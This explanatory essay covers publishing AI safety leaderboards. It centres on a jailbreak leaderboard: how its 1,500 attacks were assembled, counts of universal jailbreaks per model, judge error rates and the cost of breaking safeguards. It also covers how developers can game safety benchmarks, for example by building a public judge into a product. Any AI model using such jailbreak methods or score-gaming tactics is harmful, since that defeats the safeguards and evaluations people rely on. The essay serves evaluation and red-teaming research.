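*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI built 1,500 attacks from 67 techniques, most of them public. Software made 1,000 of the attacks by combining techniques at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The harmful requests covered five fields: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and hacking. If an attack did well on small samples of a field's requests, FAR.AI tested it on all 72 requests in that field and counted it as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them.

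| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

A small flaw in a comparison can erase a two-point lead. If two systems respond safely to 80% and 78% of requests, a judge that wrongly marks one in 40 of the leader's safe answers as unsafe would make them tie. The gap in this table is far too large for a small flaw to erase. If Claude Fable 5 were as easy to break as Gemini, about 46% of the expert attacks should have worked. Many of those attacks resemble one another, but even if we count only 23 independent attacks, one for each core strategy, the chance of all of them failing would be less than one in a million.

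The test conditions differed slightly, but the main difference worked against the leaders, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI first screened them at a medium reasoning setting and the other two models at a high one, and higher reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones. Its miss rates for Gemini and the older Grok 4.3 were similar. Nobody knows its miss rate for the leaders, because the 200 responses that staff checked from earlier Claude and GPT models contained no successful attacks. Still, the judge would have to be extremely bad at recognising the leaders' failures to produce two rows of zeros.

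In biology, however, the test does not separate the models, because the random attacks included no universal jailbreak for any of the four. The judge missed a third of the successful biological attacks in the checked sample. At that rate, even an attack that worked on every request would be expected to score 67%, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate for strong attacks is probably lower, since half of the main sample was responses the judge had rejected, and expert attacks on Grok 4.3 reached that threshold in biology ten times. Still, someone worried about biological weapons can't rely on the overall ranking.

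"None found" also does not rule out rare weaknesses. The 67 techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. If one in 100,000 were a universal jailbreak, there would be at least 1,000 universal jailbreaks, yet a random sample of 1,000 attacks would miss them all 99% of the time. Kaur makes a similar calculation for a benchmark of 520 requests. A clean result cuts the odds that a system's harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of almost 14, but cuts the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by a factor of only 1.3.

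FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies and did not test agents. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute had broken every leading system it had tested, though those were older models. The leaderboard therefore shows only that two models are much harder to break with common attacks.

### What publication does to companies

Rankings are easy to simplify, and sometimes their own publishers do it. FAR.AI announced that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every field tested. But in the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding an attack that is universal in at least one field, and the random search behind that figure found no universal attack in biology.

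Companies have stronger reasons to simplify. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* that benchmark results often appear in reports on commercial products, whatever the benchmark's creators intended. A developer can also choose which result to report. Suppose it tests ten versions of a system, each with a true safety score of 80%, and gives each version its own random sample of 400 items. On average, the highest score will be about 83% through luck alone.

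Other methods raise the score without making the product correspondingly safer. If the judge is public, a developer can build it into the product and block every answer that the judge would fail. The product then gets a perfect score, even if it still gives harmful answers that the judge wrongly passes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Yu and colleagues warn that strong benchmark results can also create a false sense of security.

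There is little evidence about how often pressure or gaming changes what companies do. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten biological weaknesses found in Grok 4.3, but both models came out before the leaderboard. Davies reports that the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, also before the leaderboard existed. Companies evidently strengthen safeguards for other reasons, so an improvement after publication would not prove that the ranking caused it.

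There is better evidence that rankings improve disclosure, since companies' scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose once they could respond to their initial marks. But this doesn't show that their products became safer.

FAR.AI could test for both effects by keeping some attacks secret and repeating the whole test after a year. If a company's defences improved against the published techniques but not the secret ones, it probably tailored them to the test. Similar gains on both would suggest that its safeguards had really improved. A comparison with unranked companies would help show whether the ranking was the reason.

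### Six ways to publish one table

Suppose a publisher has tested four systems, with 200 tests in each of three categories. Each figure is the share of tests in which the system behaved safely.

| System | Resisting attacks | Protecting private data | Avoiding harmful actions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 95% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| U | 94% | 90% | 86% | 90% |
| V | 99% | 97% | 71% | 89% |
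| W | 80% | 78% | 55% | 71% |

The publisher could present these results in six forms:

| Form | Published result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Full order | T, U, V, W | The first three are a point apart, while W is 18 points behind |
| Order with rank intervals | T, U and V: 1–3; W: 4 | V's weakness, and the size of W's deficit |
| Tiers | Upper: T, U, V; lower: W | Any difference within the upper tier |
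| Profile by category | The three category scores | Nothing in the scores, but readers must weigh them |
| Partial order | T above U; T, U and V above W | The size of the gaps, and the role of chance |
| Minimum standard of 80% in each category | Pass: T, U; fail: V, W | V fails one category and W fails two |

A full order lets T's developer advertise first place on the basis of a one-point lead. Rank intervals and tiers prevent that, but both make V look interchangeable with T and U. V is the best choice for a chatbot that only answers questions, but it is much riskier than T or U for an agent with access to a company's files. Only the profile shows this directly, though it also lets V's developer advertise first place in two categories and omit the third.

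Tiers are easy to read, but their labels depend on where the publisher sets the cutoffs. Timm and colleagues call a safeguard weak if breaking it costs less than $500, moderate up to $5,000 and strong above that. For hacking, Gemini is moderate at $581 if the attacker first tries each attack on a few requests, but strong at $6,200 if the attacker runs the full test on every attack. Gemini's safeguards are the same in both cases, and Grok is cheaper to break in both. A publisher can instead form tiers by grouping neighbours in the ranking whose rank intervals share at least one rank, as Xu and colleagues do.

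A partial order ranks one system above another only if the first is at least as good in every category. It leaves V unranked against T and U, because V is better in two categories and worse in the third. For the pairs that are ranked, the publisher doesn't need to test whether the order changes with the category weights. But T ranks above U because of three one-point leads, all of which could be chance. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) avoids this problem by ranking a pair only when the confidence interval for the gap excludes zero. If we apply that rule in every category, we can conclude only that W ranks below the other three.

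The same approach works for a shortlist. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) sorts entries into those certainly in the top group, those certainly outside it, and those unresolved. If a buyer wants the two safest systems by average score, W is certainly outside that group and the other three are unresolved.

A minimum standard suits decisions where a system must meet a legal or practical minimum. FAR.AI's standard requires a model to withstand combinations of known attacks that other developers already defend against. Failing it is informative because a known remedy exists, but passing is little evidence that a model can withstand attacks the standard doesn't cover. The result also depends on the threshold. In the invented table, V would pass at 70%, and no system would pass at 90%.

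For most purposes, the best choice is a profile with a rank interval for the average, plus a minimum standard for any category where failure would be unacceptable. A full ranking adds useful information only when the intervals are narrow and the systems have similar strengths.

### Calculating a rank interval

A rank interval gives the range of places that a system could plausibly hold. For the invented table, the publisher could calculate it as follows:

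1. Draw 200 tests at random from each category's 200, returning each to the pool before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all four systems' results on each test together.
2. Recalculate the averages and rank the systems.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and record each system's ranks.
4. Remove the best 2.5% and worst 2.5% of each system's ranks. The remaining range is its 95% rank interval.

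If the systems fail independently of one another, T comes first in about 68% of the draws, U in 25% and V in 7%. Each also comes third often enough that its rank interval is 1–3, while W is almost always last.

Ordinary resampling is overconfident when systems are truly tied. One of them will usually be ahead in the original sample by luck, and resampling preserves much of that lead. In the simulations in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), ordinary resampling intervals contained the full range of true ranks only about 66% of the time when there were ties. Xu and colleagues reduce the problem by drawing fewer tests than the benchmark contains. Neuhof and Benjamini instead test every pair of systems for a significant difference. A system's best possible rank is one more than the number of systems significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of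 systems minus the number significantly worse. These intervals contained the true ranks about 98% of the time when there were ties.

An interval covers only the kinds of variation that the publisher resamples. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini analysed 15 models' answers to questions in 57 subjects, each asked with 100 different prompt wordings. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, which describes performance on those exact questions, the models' ranks were clearly distinct. When they treated the subjects as a sample from a wider range, to describe what might happen with new subjects, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The average scores were the same in both analyses.

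The same reasoning applies to scaffolds. If T, U, V and W are finished products, each one's scaffold is part of what the publisher is ranking and should stay fixed. If they are models tested in one shared scaffold, W's interval of exactly 4 holds only for that scaffold. To get a more general interval, the publisher would have to test all four models in several scaffolds and resample scaffolds as well as tests. Two scaffolds are too few for this to work well, because half the draws would contain only one of them and resampling would capture, on average, only half of the variance from the choice of scaffold. With only two, publishing a separate ranking for each is clearer.

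The publisher should also have judge models mark the same answers more than once. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that a judge model with a fixed version and its randomness setting at zero still changes some close verdicts when it marks identical answers again. Repeated marking reveals this instability, but not a bias that the judge repeats every time. To detect such a bias, the publisher should use several judges and check each one against human labels for every system.

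Even when an interval is valid, a trivial gap can look important, because with enough tests T's one-point lead over U would become statistically clear. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting an indifference margin, such as two points, and treating smaller differences as ties. The publisher should choose the margin before seeing the results.

### What the publisher should disclose

Yu and colleagues turned their review of 210 safety benchmarks into a checklist for benchmark designers. BenchRisk, by McGregor and colleagues, lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 measures against these failures. Each failure has a severity and a likelihood, both between 0 and 1, and its risk is their product. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8 and a likelihood of 1. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8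 to 0.24.

The two lists and the problems with published rankings suggest that a publisher should disclose:

- whether each entry is a model or a system, with its version, test date, settings, scaffold, safeguards and budget;
- the number and source of the test items in each category, the risks left out, and the results by category;
- what counts as a success, how many attempts were allowed, and how missing or unreadable answers were treated;
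- the judge's version and instructions, and its error rates for each entry;
- the rule for combining scores, and how far the order changes under other reasonable rules;
- confidence or rank intervals, with a statement of what was resampled;
- any payment, prior access or help that could favour an entrant, and the number of versions each developer tested;
- a date for the next update, since both products and attacks change.

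A published safety ranking needs more than disclaimers. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of the benchmarks they reviewed acknowledged uncertainty, mostly in general warnings. Their worked example, the 2024 edition of AIR-Bench, documents its sources well and reports high agreement between its judge and human markers, but it gives refusal rates without confidence intervals and doesn't fully record the models' settings. A reader would have trouble telling whether a later change in score came from the model or from the test.

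Publishing a test in full can shorten its useful life. Yu and colleagues ask for enough documentation for others to repeat a test, while BenchRisk gives credit for keeping test items and judges private. Most of the 26 benchmarks that McGregor and colleagues scored did poorly on longevity, mainly because academic researchers publish their data. AILuminate, from MLCommons, keeps its judge private and scored 75 out of 100 on longevity, while BBQ scored zero. FAR.AI's compromise is a public report on its methods and error rates, with the full details available on request to governments, developers and established researchers. Developers can then fix the weaknesses, but the next edition will need new attacks to show whether the fixes work beyond the original ones.

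BenchRisk is more useful as a checklist than as a ranking of benchmarks. At least one of its creators had also worked on AILuminate, which came first with an average score of 74. When five reviewers scored BBQ separately, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 measures. McGregor and colleagues plan to accept benchmark makers' statements about their own practices without requiring evidence, so future scores will depend partly on the makers' honesty.
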